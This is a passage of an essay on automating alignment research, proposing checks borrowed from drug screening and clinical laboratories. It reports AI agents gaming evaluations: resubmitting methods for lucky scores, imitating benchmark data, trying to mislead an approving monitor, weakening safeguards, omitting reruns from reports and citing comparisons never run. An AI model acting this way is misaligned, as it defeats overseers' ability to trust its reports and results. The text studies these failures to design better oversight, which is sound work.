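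Models have improved since these tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Running time is easy to measure, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. The team should sort its tasks again whenever it gets a new model, and the measurable ones will probably move to agents first.

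### What a success rate adds

An agent may be bad at a task that is easy to check. Code that serves models is arguably easier to check than the monitoring of training runs, since tests can show whether the code runs fast enough and gives the right output. Yet according to OpenAI figures in EconoTimes, agents' success rate was 25% for writing serving code and 79% for monitoring.

If the check is reliable, such failures mostly cost time. Suppose a person would need h hours to do a task and c hours to check an agent's attempt, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed attempt, delegation takes on average

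c + (1 − p) × h

hours of the person's time instead of h. It saves time only if c is smaller than p × h. Take a task that would occupy a person for three hours. At the 46% that OpenAI estimated in October for tasks of two to four hours, delegation pays if the check takes less than about 83 minutes. At 25% the limit is 45 minutes, and at 79% it is nearly two and a half hours.

A low success rate does more harm when the check is unreliable. If a reviewer approves all the good work and one failure in ten, about 3% of the work she approves is wrong when agents succeed 79% of the time. That share rises to about 10% when they succeed 46% of the time, and to 23% when they succeed 25% of the time. These figures are probably too high for OpenAI's agents, because their failures include cases where an agent got stuck and needed help, which nobody would mistake for finished work. Still, a team that hands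 over a task its agents usually fail at should expect more errors to get through, even with the same reviewers.

### How chemists closed the loop

Chemists often grade a self-driving laboratory by how much of its cycle runs without people. At the lowest level, software suggests an experiment, and a person carries it out and enters the result. At higher levels, people step in only at certain points, for example to move samples between machines. In a closed loop, as in the Merck project, machines run the whole cycle and people choose the goal. The highest level, a laboratory that also chooses its own goals, is still mostly an aspiration.

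Such a grade can mislead when applied to a whole laboratory. In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe an automated laboratory they built at Argonne National Laboratory to find solvents that keep the charged molecules of one type of battery stable. Air ruins the samples, and the best solvents take the longest to test because the molecules break down so slowly in them.

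The group tried four ways of measuring. The one it trusted most tracks the charged molecules directly, but needed four months of instrument time for 15 combinations. The second used an instrument with a robot that could handle 120 sample tubes, but its signals were too complicated for software to interpret without much human supervision. The third gave clear signals but let in air whenever the needle pierced a seal. Finally, the group put plate readers inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen and recorded only how the color of each sample faded. This gave much less information per sample, but the group could run 768 samples a week, and software could interpret the results.

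Even then, some solvents dissolved the plastic plates, dew on the seals distorted the readings, and a misaligned robot once picked up a whole plate. People still had to obtain about 150 chemicals and prepare them by hand. The software's choice of experiments was only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial, and the advantage shrank as the search went on. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the digital part is often the easiest. They stopped while they were still finding promising solvents, because each new one had become too expensive.

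An alignment team should likewise expect that people will often have to turn a task into one with a usable measure before agents can take it over, and this may be harder than the task itself. The measure will also leave things out. The chemists could check one of their compromises by running the same reaction on a cheap instrument and a far more powerful one, and the two showed similar trends. A team that replaces close reading of transcripts with an automatic honesty score can run a similar check on a small scale by having people read a hundred transcripts closely and seeing whether the score agrees with them. This check is weaker than the chemists' because a persuasive transcript can fool a careful reader too. Agents may also learn to raise the score without becoming more honest, a problem the chemists did not face because solvents can't adapt to the plate reader.

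### What limits automation

Researchers disagree about how many tasks will eventually move to agents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, is fairly hopeful. He argues that much of the field is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Other parts are conceptual, and people check them mainly by thinking about the arguments, which is a comparatively weak check. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to improve evaluation. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise stronger systems, how training carries over to new situations, and how to catch a model that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues power. With better evaluation, people could safely hand over more of the conceptual work.

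In Anthropic's version of this plan, if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train models to judge fuzzier things, such as how well a research project is scoped. Anthropic also suggests that the volume of agents' work might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. The April experiment gives some support to the point about volume, but less to the rest of the plan, which needs methods that work outside the setting where agents found them.

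Carlsmith doesn't think success is assured. Scheming AIs might sabotage the research, and companies might not put in enough time, staff or computing power. Carlsmith also notes that a reviewer usually has good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. Such evidence is harder to get for an agent, so the reviewer has to rely more on the output itself.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees formulating questions and deciding which ones matter as the main limit on automation. Africa expects agents to take over a task sooner if its output is easy to verify, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the work draws on few fields. Running a standard set of tests on a new model fits all five conditions well, while defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to be confident that a test measures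 it fits most of them poorly. An agent can propose many definitions, but somebody has to recognize the one that captures the original concern. In March 2026, Africa predicted nearly full automation of well-specified work within six to twelve months. For formulating questions, Africa predicted roughly a twofold improvement and no real leap within 18 months, but admits that the quantitative evidence for this is thin.

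*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the belief that the research will speed up as models get smarter, so that most of it can happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the paper is right, a better model won't help much in a company that hasn't arranged for anyone to judge the model's output.

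The recent evidence is mixed. The two rejected papers fit Africa's view, but Africa co-authored the study, so they are not quite independent support. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers still criticized agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Africa also expected well-defined mathematics to lag behind machine-learning engineering by six to twelve months, which looks too cautious given the mathematical results OpenAI released in October. The forecast about judgment could also turn out to be too cautious.

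Better ideas from agents wouldn't settle the dispute, though, because Carlsmith's plan depends on better evaluation. The main disagreement is probably over how many conceptual questions experiments can answer. If two definitions of deception predict different behavior in some situation, agents can set up the situation and see what happens. But if the definitions differ only over which behavior people ought to worry about, no experiment will decide between them. Africa allows for the more hopeful case, and names new ways of checking alignment claims as the biggest single thing that could speed up the harder work.

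A team can automate routine procedures that people have already designed without first settling who is right. But it needs to watch which questions it chooses to study. Measurable work takes less effort with agents, so a busy team can easily drift toward work its agents can score and neglect the questions that made the research worth doing.

### Sorting five tasks

Here is how the invented team might sort five of its own tasks.

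Agents can run the existing sycophancy test on each new version of a model by themselves. People have already fixed the questions and settings, a script can confirm that the run used them, and anyone who doubts a score can easily repeat the run. These reports are good candidates for the 3 in 12 that software settles, as long as people audit a sample.

A team looking for a training method that reduces sycophancy should have agents do the search, because the team can measure success. Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures was a search of this type. The April experiment shows how readily agents find shortcuts, so the team should keep a second set of questions hidden from them. A person should also read the code of any method before the team adopts it, because any faults in it will carry over to later models.

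When a test needs three hundred questions that sound like they came from real users, agents write them and a person reads them all, which takes an hour or two. No script can reliably score realism, but people who have read many real conversations can usually spot a question that nobody would ask. A bad question does little harm if the reviewer removes it before the test.

**Changing the software that monitors the agents.** Much of this work is clearly defined, and agents may well be good at it. But an error in the monitoring software could hide many others. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. On the hypothetical team, agents may propose changes and write tests for them, but a person must approve each change, and the agents don't have permission to deploy it themselves.

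**Deciding what counts as deception in an agent's report.** Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether either report was deceptive, and no measurement would settle the question. Every later honesty test would also depend on the team's answer. People should therefore decide what counts as deception, just as they should decide whether a model is safe to release. Agents can collect borderline cases and find examples that are deceptive under one definition but not another. They shouldn't choose between the definitions, because they would then be setting the standard for their own reports.

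## Building checks into experiments before results are known

People who know how an experiment came out can usually find a reason to keep a result they like, and agents trained to win approval probably can too. A team can prevent much of this by setting its comparisons, tests and rules for rejecting a run before anyone sees a score. Drug-screening laboratories have long done this. Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures shows how similar precautions work with research agents.

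### Control samples and the Z′ factor

In a large drug screen, some plates will go wrong. A nozzle clogs, an enzyme loses its activity, or the outer wells dry out. The detector still produces a number for every well, and the numbers may look normal. Control wells expose the problem. In a search for drugs that block an enzyme, control wells with no blocker should give a strong signal, and those with a known blocker should give a weak one.

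Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, proposed a measure of how clearly the two groups differ. Screeners write it as Z′ when they calculate it from the controls:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the mean readings of the positive controls (with the known blocker) and the negative controls (without it), and σp and σn are the corresponding standard deviations.

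Suppose the wells without a blocker average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the wells with one average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If the readings follow a bell curve, nearly all of them lie within three standard deviations of their mean. The first group should therefore stay above 85 and the second below 32, which leaves an empty band 53 wide. Z′ is the width of this band divided by the distance between the means, so it is 53/80, or 0.66. If both standard deviations doubled, Z′ would drop to about a third.

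Z′ is always below 1, and when it is below 0 the two groups may overlap. According to GraphPad's *Calculating a Z-factor to assess the quality of a screening assay*, Zhang and colleagues rated values above 0.5 as excellent and values from 0 to 0.5 as marginal. GraphPad, a statistics software company, acknowledges that the factor of three is arbitrary but says experience has shown the measure to be useful.

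Laboratories set different minimums. The *Assay Guidance Manual*, a handbook from the drug company Eli Lilly and a US government research center, recommends at least 0.4 on every plate when a laboratory validates a new test. *Effective drug combinations in breast, colon and pancreatic cancer cells*, a large screen, accepted single plates above 0.3 if the average for the set reached 0.4. *Snakebite drug discovery*, a search for substances that block a venom toxin, reports 0.93.

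A strict minimum for Z′ can do harm. *Z' Does Not Need to Be > 0.5* (Bar and Zweifach, 2020) reports simulated screens of 40,000 compounds, about a hundred of which blocked at least half of the target's activity. Even at a Z′ of 0, a high enough threshold picked out 74 compounds, 59 of which held up on retesting, though it missed about half of the good ones. At a Z′ of 0.5, a screen with the same success rate on retesting found 84% of them. So a noisy test can still be useful if the laboratory sets a high threshold and retests whatever passes. Bar and Zweifach also found that better tests miss fewer good compounds, which is compatible with the research described in the University of Bath's *New drug discoveries are closely linked to the quality of lab procedures*, where the quality of a test affected the discovery of real drugs more than people had thought.

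Bar and Zweifach also describe how a good Z′ can be misleading. In an earlier screen, they looked for compounds that would compete with an activating chemical for a binding site on a protein. They used a very large dose of the activator, which gave a strong signal and raised Z′ above 0.5. They now suspect the dose was too large for any competitor to show an effect.

### Controls for an alignment experiment

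An alignment team can use the same idea. Suppose the invented team wants its agents to find a training method that makes a model less sycophantic, and measures how often the model gives in when a user states a wrong answer. Before the search starts, the team prepares three controls:

- **A treatment known to work.** The team retrains the model with a published method that it has already confirmed on this model. If the score doesn't improve, something is wrong with the training or the test.
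- **A treatment known to do nothing.** The team retrains the model for just as long on ordinary text that has no bearing on flattery. If the score improves anyway, the agents' methods may owe their gains to the mere fact of retraining.
- **A model with a known fault.** The team trains a copy to flatter users and runs the test on it. A test that gives this copy a good score can't support a claim about any other model.

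Suppose the model gives in on 40% of questions after the useless treatment and 25% after the effective one, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points between repeated training runs. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × 5/15 = 0, so the team can't reliably distinguish a good method from a useless one with a single run. If the team averages four runs for each method, the standard deviations of the averages are half as large and Z′ rises to 0.5. The improvement is probably worth four times the computing, at least for methods that look promising.

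The calculation assumes that the four runs are independent. *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, another chapter of the handbook, warns that repeated wells in one run often share errors and so don't truly repeat the experiment. Similarly, four training runs on the same set of examples share any flaws in those examples. The team should generate new examples for each run if it can.

Estimating the scatter is also harder for an alignment team. ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics*, a guide from a screening facility at Harvard, recommends filling at least one 384-well plate with controls, half of them positive and half negative. With only ten training runs for each type of control, an alignment team's estimated standard deviations could easily be off by a quarter, so the team shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a Z′ of 0.4 and one of 0.5.

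The known fault in the control should resemble the faults the team worries about. A model that praises every user is easy to catch, and a test that catches it may still miss a model that gives in only when the user claims to be a doctor, so it helps to add a subtler case. The handbook does something similar with a third control whose signal lies midway between the other two. But a fault the team trained into a model on purpose may still differ from one that arises by accident, and the team can't check this for faults it hasn't yet seen.

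Laboratories also repeat their controls throughout the work, because conditions change. The screen in *Reduced Maintenance DNA Methylation Thresholds Enable Sensitive Reporter Assays for UHRF1 and DNMT1 Inhibition* included a quality-control plate after every eight test plates. When a laboratory changes an important reagent, the handbook recommends running the old and new versions side by side. For an alignment team, the AI model that grades answers is the closest equivalent to a reagent. If the supplier updates that model halfway through a search, scores from before and after the update may not be comparable, and the team should grade the controls again before trusting either set.

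Control compounds should also get the same handling as the compounds under test. The invented team can give its control runs ordinary names and pass them through the same scripts as its other runs. It should commit in advance to discarding the whole batch if a control fails, including any result it was hoping for.

### How the August study fixed its checks in advance

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August study in detail. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, sycophancy, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

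For each failure, people first chose a small open model that showed it and three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. They read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark, partly to check that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They also required the untrained model to score between 5% and 90%, because a model that scores higher has little room to improve and one that scores lower may lack the ability.

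Each search began with a literature review, in which four agents surveyed published methods and wrote them up as recipes, along with the known pitfalls of the usual measures. The review may have helped a lot. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search without internet access, the best score was 29.4% with a review and 20.7% without one. But they ran each version only once, and scores varied by more than this 8.7-point difference when they repeated a search.

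Next, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before training anything. The paper explained why the failure occurs and why the method should help, specified the data and settings, and cited at least five earlier works. The system then froze the text and published it beside the score, so an agent couldn't claim afterward that it had been testing a different idea. A team could also require each paper to predict a score and name the result that would count against the method. But freezing papers doesn't stop an agent from writing 150 of them and highlighting the one that scored best by luck.

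An AI monitor then read the agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a larger model. A second monitor compared the code with the frozen paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that changed a line had to apply again. The first monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could easily have missed the same problems as the agents.

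After about half an hour of training, the agent handed over the trained model, and a separate evaluator ran the tests. The agent received the scores but never saw the test questions or graded its own work. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it failed to improve. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is only 19%.

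The evaluator also checked whether the model had become worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. It disqualified a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. This is a loose standard because a score of 70% on a 200-question test has a margin of about 6 points on either side, so the intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

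Instruction-following probably got worse. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases, although each drop was small enough to pass the check. If the comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. They weren't fully independent, because some methods started from the same untrained model, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. To detect a 5-point drop, a team would need about 1,300 questions for this kind of check, or a more sensitive test that compares the two models' answers question by question.

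Finally, the evaluator ran a held-out test, kept under a separate user account that the agents could not read. This test covered the same kind of failure in a different setting. For hidden instructions, for example, the model used tools in the held-out test but not in the agents' own benchmarks.

A longer experiment shows why it matters to set such rules early. Twelve agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten respects at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48, but it refused too many harmless requests, and a rule fixed in advance disqualified it. The best version that passed scored less than 22. A team that had seen the 48 first might well have persuaded itself to accept more refusals. The winner only just met the limit, and with 340 versions to choose from, one could have passed by chance, so the team should measure the winner's refusals again. As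 a further control, the team could also have scored a model that refuses everything before starting the search, which would have shown that such a model does well on the safety score alone.

### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly every comparison made using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke misbehavior and another rates the tested model's responses. These results are good evidence that the agents found more than tricks for particular benchmarks.

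The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and were given up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure. This matters especially with a geometric mean, because a promising idea that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero, and the researchers had no chance to fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between researchers and agents. They suggest that people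 choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Anthropic's summary also makes the difference look larger than it was by comparing the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. On deception, the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. The best human and agent methods for deception relied on the same central idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

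Chen and colleagues also started 30 agent runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Different starting hints had helped in the April experiment, but in August, five agents that started from five different human ideas were trying much the same kinds of method after about 20 attempts. Where a reliable score exists, a good starting idea may not matter much, because the agents soon move on to other methods.

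### Cheating, and the luck of the best score

After the runs, AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases were of more than one kind. None of the 39 became a reported method, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

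The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught, and nobody knows how much they missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but the company warns that future models may not.

Resubmitting a method counts as cheating here because the agents kept only the highest result. When a laboratory repeats a measurement, which is normally good practice, it keeps every result and averages them. One agent described its resubmissions as replication, in what it called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

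An honest search has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose agents submit 150 equally good methods, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that a given score is less than 2.6 standard deviations too high is 99.53%, so the chance that this holds for all 150 is 0.9953^150, or about one half. About half the time, then, the top score is more than 5.2 points too high, and the team could mistake that method for a clear winner.

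The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of attempts, reaching only a little under 7 points with 1,500 methods. It is smaller when the methods differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the noise, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 7.5 points above the average, and about half of that gap will reflect a real difference in quality. Picking the top method is therefore still sensible, but its score overstates how good it is.

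Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results. An error of 5 points would hardly affect the conclusion on deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run. It would matter more for sycophancy, where the best method closed 26%, and it could easily change which of two methods with similar scores ranks first.

### A fresh run on a test used once

The remedy is to retrain the chosen method from scratch and report its score on a test that played no part in the choice. The winning method may have had a lucky training run, and it may also have happened to suit the original test questions. Retraining on the same data removes the first kind of luck and new questions remove the second, so both are needed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four new runs has a standard error of 1 point.

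A test loses this value as soon as somebody uses it to choose between methods. In the August study, Chen and colleagues selected the leading method with the best held-out score on each failure for further tests. If the noise is again 2 points, selecting the best of three equally good methods this way overstates the winner's score by about 1.7 points on average. Chen and colleagues therefore relied on Petri, which they had not used to choose anything, as the final test.

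For two of the failures, they also ran Petri on methods from further down the ranking. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The search had clearly found something useful, but the methods seem not to have improved between the middle of the ranking and the top. A method from the very bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, although it had slightly improved the benchmark results. On hidden instructions, the winner did a little better than the middle method, 2.1 against 2.5. Four methods for each failure are too few to determine why progress slowed. Further gains on the benchmarks may no longer have made the models safer, or the small models may have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them.

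Another part of the study lacked this safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was trying to raise its score on a Petri audit, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on that audit. The released model's 72% was not selected this way, so the real difference is probably larger than 7 points.

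The hypothetical team can avoid this by writing three sets of sycophancy questions. Agents use the first set during the search, and the team uses the second to choose among the finalists. One person restricts access to the third set, which is for the final test, and records every use. If the team resumes the search after a disappointing final score, the third set has begun to guide the work, and the team needs to write another. A reviewer then has to spend another hour or two reading the new questions, but that is worth doing to avoid adopting a method that doesn't work.

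### What these checks cannot catch

All of these precautions assume that the test measures the right thing. The statistical chapter of the *Assay Guidance Manual* explicitly assumes that somebody has already established the test's biological relevance. A screen can have a Z′ of 0.9 and still target an enzyme that has nothing to do with the disease.

An improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to others that test for the same failure. Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one test for hidden instructions. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but only 2% on a second test for the same failure and −12% on a third, meaning the model got worse. They repeated the experiment with three tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and again almost none of the improvement carried over. Using several benchmarks helps, but only if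 they don't all leave out the same thing.

The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. The later version says that "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" decided this, and its title limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The change is an improvement because fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks.

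A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. More testing against the specification would not have helped, because pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. According to the comment, it took researchers from outside engineering to identify the problem.

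Tests also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 200 conversations will miss it 98% of the time. Even if the model passes all 200, its failure rate could still be 1.5%. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has described yet, so agents have no score to improve and the team has no control to prepare. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the record of earlier generations of AI systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next one. They also suggest tools that would turn a few examples of a newly found failure into a full test. These tools would shorten the delay before a test exists, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples.

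The study also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo. Its agents made little effort to hide what they were doing, so the study provides little evidence of how well its safeguards would work against an agent that deliberately sabotages the research.

Controls and held-out tests can catch some of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss, but only the kinds that people already know how to measure. Someone still has to read the work to look for other kinds.

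## Choosing which results people read and measuring what they miss

The invented team can't properly read every report, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones people read. It also needs to know how many serious errors its readers miss. Clinical laboratories are a good guide to choosing what people read, because many of them release most results without a person looking at them. Physics and forensic science have better examples of how to measure missed errors.

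### How a laboratory releases a result by itself

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the system at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. When an analyzer there reports a patient's potassium level, software applies several rules at once:

- **Control status.** If the latest control samples read wrong, the software stops releasing results for that test.
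- **Instrument flags.** The analyzer reports trouble with the sample, such as a clot, residue from the previous sample or too many burst red cells.
- **Plausible range.** The reading must lie within the limits the laboratory has set, which for potassium are those of healthy people. A dangerously high or low reading always goes to a person, and the laboratory tells the doctor.
- **The patient's last result.** If the patient had the same test in the past 90 days, the new reading must be within 14.4% of the old one. Laboratories call this a delta check.
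- **Related results.** A very high potassium together with a very low calcium suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample.

If a reading breaks even one rule, the software sends it to a specialist and shows which rule it broke.

The delta check dates from 1974, when, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it as a way to find samples labeled with the wrong patient's name. Many laboratories now calculate its limit from two kinds of ordinary variation:

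limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(a² + b²)

Here a is the variation of the measurement and b is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. The √2 is there because both the old and new results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone exceeds it about 5% of the time. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this method at a Beijing hospital. For the thyroid hormone free thyroxine, a is 7.0% and b is 7.7%, so the limit is about 29%. For TSH, the hormone that controls the thyroid, b is 21.2% and the limit is about 62%. A 40% change would therefore be suspicious for free thyroxine but within the limit for TSH.

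A delta check detects mix-ups best when a quantity is steady within each person but differs a lot between people. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, divide the variation within people by the variation between them and prefer quantities with a ratio below 0.6. Creatinine is a good candidate at 0.27, but potassium is a poor one at 0.74 because one patient's potassium looks much like another's.

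The standard general guideline is still CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006). CLSI, an American standards institute, also publishes advice for particular kinds of laboratory, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, which it reaffirmed in 2025. Rimac and colleagues, writing for Croatian laboratories, give the most practical instructions. Before releasing anything automatically, a laboratory should test every rule with made-up results just below, at and just above the limit, and then compare the software's decisions on real results with people's. Staff should be able to stop automatic release at any time, and should recheck the rules at least once a year and whenever the rules or the measurements change. Çinpolat's laboratory spent about six months on this and evaluated some 1.3 million results.

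### How much gets through, and which errors

Çinpolat's system released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because a single held result holds up the whole tube. Other laboratories have a smaller gap. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, 91% to 96% of individual clotting tests passed, as did about 79% of whole samples. Gao and colleagues at first released 75% of thyroid samples. They then read some of the held samples, found that a few limits were too tight, and loosened them, which raised the share released to 78%.

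A research report, like a tube with several readings, passes only if all its parts pass. If a report makes ten claims and each independently has a 90% chance of passing the rules, the whole report has only a 35% chance. The invented team's hope of having software settle 3 of 12 reports is therefore reasonable, and a target of 75% would probably push the team to loosen the rules.

The most worrying laboratory error is one where every reading looks normal. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler et al., 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 tubes contain another patient's blood, and says the true share is probably higher. Such samples often escape both the delta check and the staff who review results. People aren't especially good at spotting them even when they try. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time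 Quality Control* describes an experiment in which researchers planted mix-ups in diabetes results. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, a statistical model scored 0.79 and the best laboratory expert 0.73.

A research agent can make the same mistake by testing the wrong version of a model, and the score will look ordinary. Laboratories use barcodes to help prevent mix-ups. A team can do the equivalent with little effort by having a script compute a digital fingerprint of the model file and compare it with that of the model named in the report.

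### Release rules for agents' reports

For routine runs of the sycophancy test, the laboratory's rules carry over fairly directly:

| Laboratory rule | Equivalent for the sycophancy test |
|---|---|
| Control status | In the same batch, the model trained to flatter users scored badly and an unchanged reference model got its usual score |
| Instrument flags | The run finished with the approved settings, and no monitor raised an alarm |
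| Right patient | The model's fingerprint matches the model named in the report |
| Plausible range | The model gave in on between 5% and 60% of the questions |
| Last result | The score is within 7 points of the previous version's |
| Related results | Every figure in the report matches the logs, and a second sycophancy test points the same way |

The 7-point limit comes from the delta-check formula. Suppose repeated runs on one model vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and harmless updates add variation between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points. The limit is then 1.96 × √2 × √(1.5² + 2²), or about 6.9 points. It should apply to improvements as well as declines, because a sudden large improvement may be real but may also mean that the test has leaked into the training data.

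Checking a paper's reported results against its logs catches many errors. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared agent-written papers with the code and outputs behind them. For the coding agent Kimi Code, 77% of papers didn't match their own records, and some reported comparisons that the agent had never run. Other agents did better. A script can find many of these mismatches, but it can't determine whether the experiment was sensible.

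Unlike blood samples, agents might adapt to the rules, so the script should read only logs that they can't edit. In Çinpolat's laboratory, once the software has held a result, any repeat of that test also goes to a person, whatever it shows. This rule seems even more useful here, because without it an agent could rerun a held test until the score fell within the limits, much as agents in Anthropic's August study resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

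Switching the model behind the research agents is like switching to a new analyzer, so the team should check the rules again each time. For a trial period, people can read every report that the software would have released. At 3 such reports a day, they will read about 60 in 20 working days, enough for a useful estimate of the error rate.

### Sorting the reports that remain

Some of the other nine reports deserve more attention than others. A team can sort them by how much depends on the result, how surprising it is and how new the method is.

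How much depends on a result matters most in deciding how closely to review it, so an important result needs a full review even if everyone expected it. Other studies may unexpectedly build on a minor result within days. The team should therefore record how closely somebody read each result and require a full review before anyone uses a lightly checked one for an important decision.

To judge whether a result is surprising, the team needs a prediction made before the result was known. The agent's plan may already contain one, and a researcher who hasn't seen the result can add another. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes prediction markets for this purpose, along with statistical thresholds and software that looks for anomalies. But selecting results by surprise misses mistakes that people wanted to believe, such as a false finding that the latest model is honest.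 Good news about safety should therefore get a closer reading, even if it was expected.

Novelty is easier to determine. A script can check whether a person has already fully reviewed the same test, dataset and type of analysis. The agent shouldn't make this judgment about its own report.

The invented team's day might then look like this:

| Treatment | Which reports | What a person does | Reports per day |
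|---|---|---|---|
| Release by rule | Routine runs that pass every rule | Nothing, apart from audits | 3 |
| Quick look | Familiar method, expected result, little depends on it | Traces the main number to its run, checks the controls and asks whether the claim goes beyond the test | 4 |
| Full review | New method, surprising result or important decision | Also reads the code and some raw outputs, and looks for other explanations | 5 |

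If a quick look takes a quarter of the time of a full review, this adds up to the work of six full reviews, and the team has time for ten. It should leave some of the remaining time free to keep the queue short, and use the rest for audits and the backlog. The team's statistics must not count a quick look as a proper check, and a reviewer who has doubts during a quick look should be able to turn it into a full review without asking permission.

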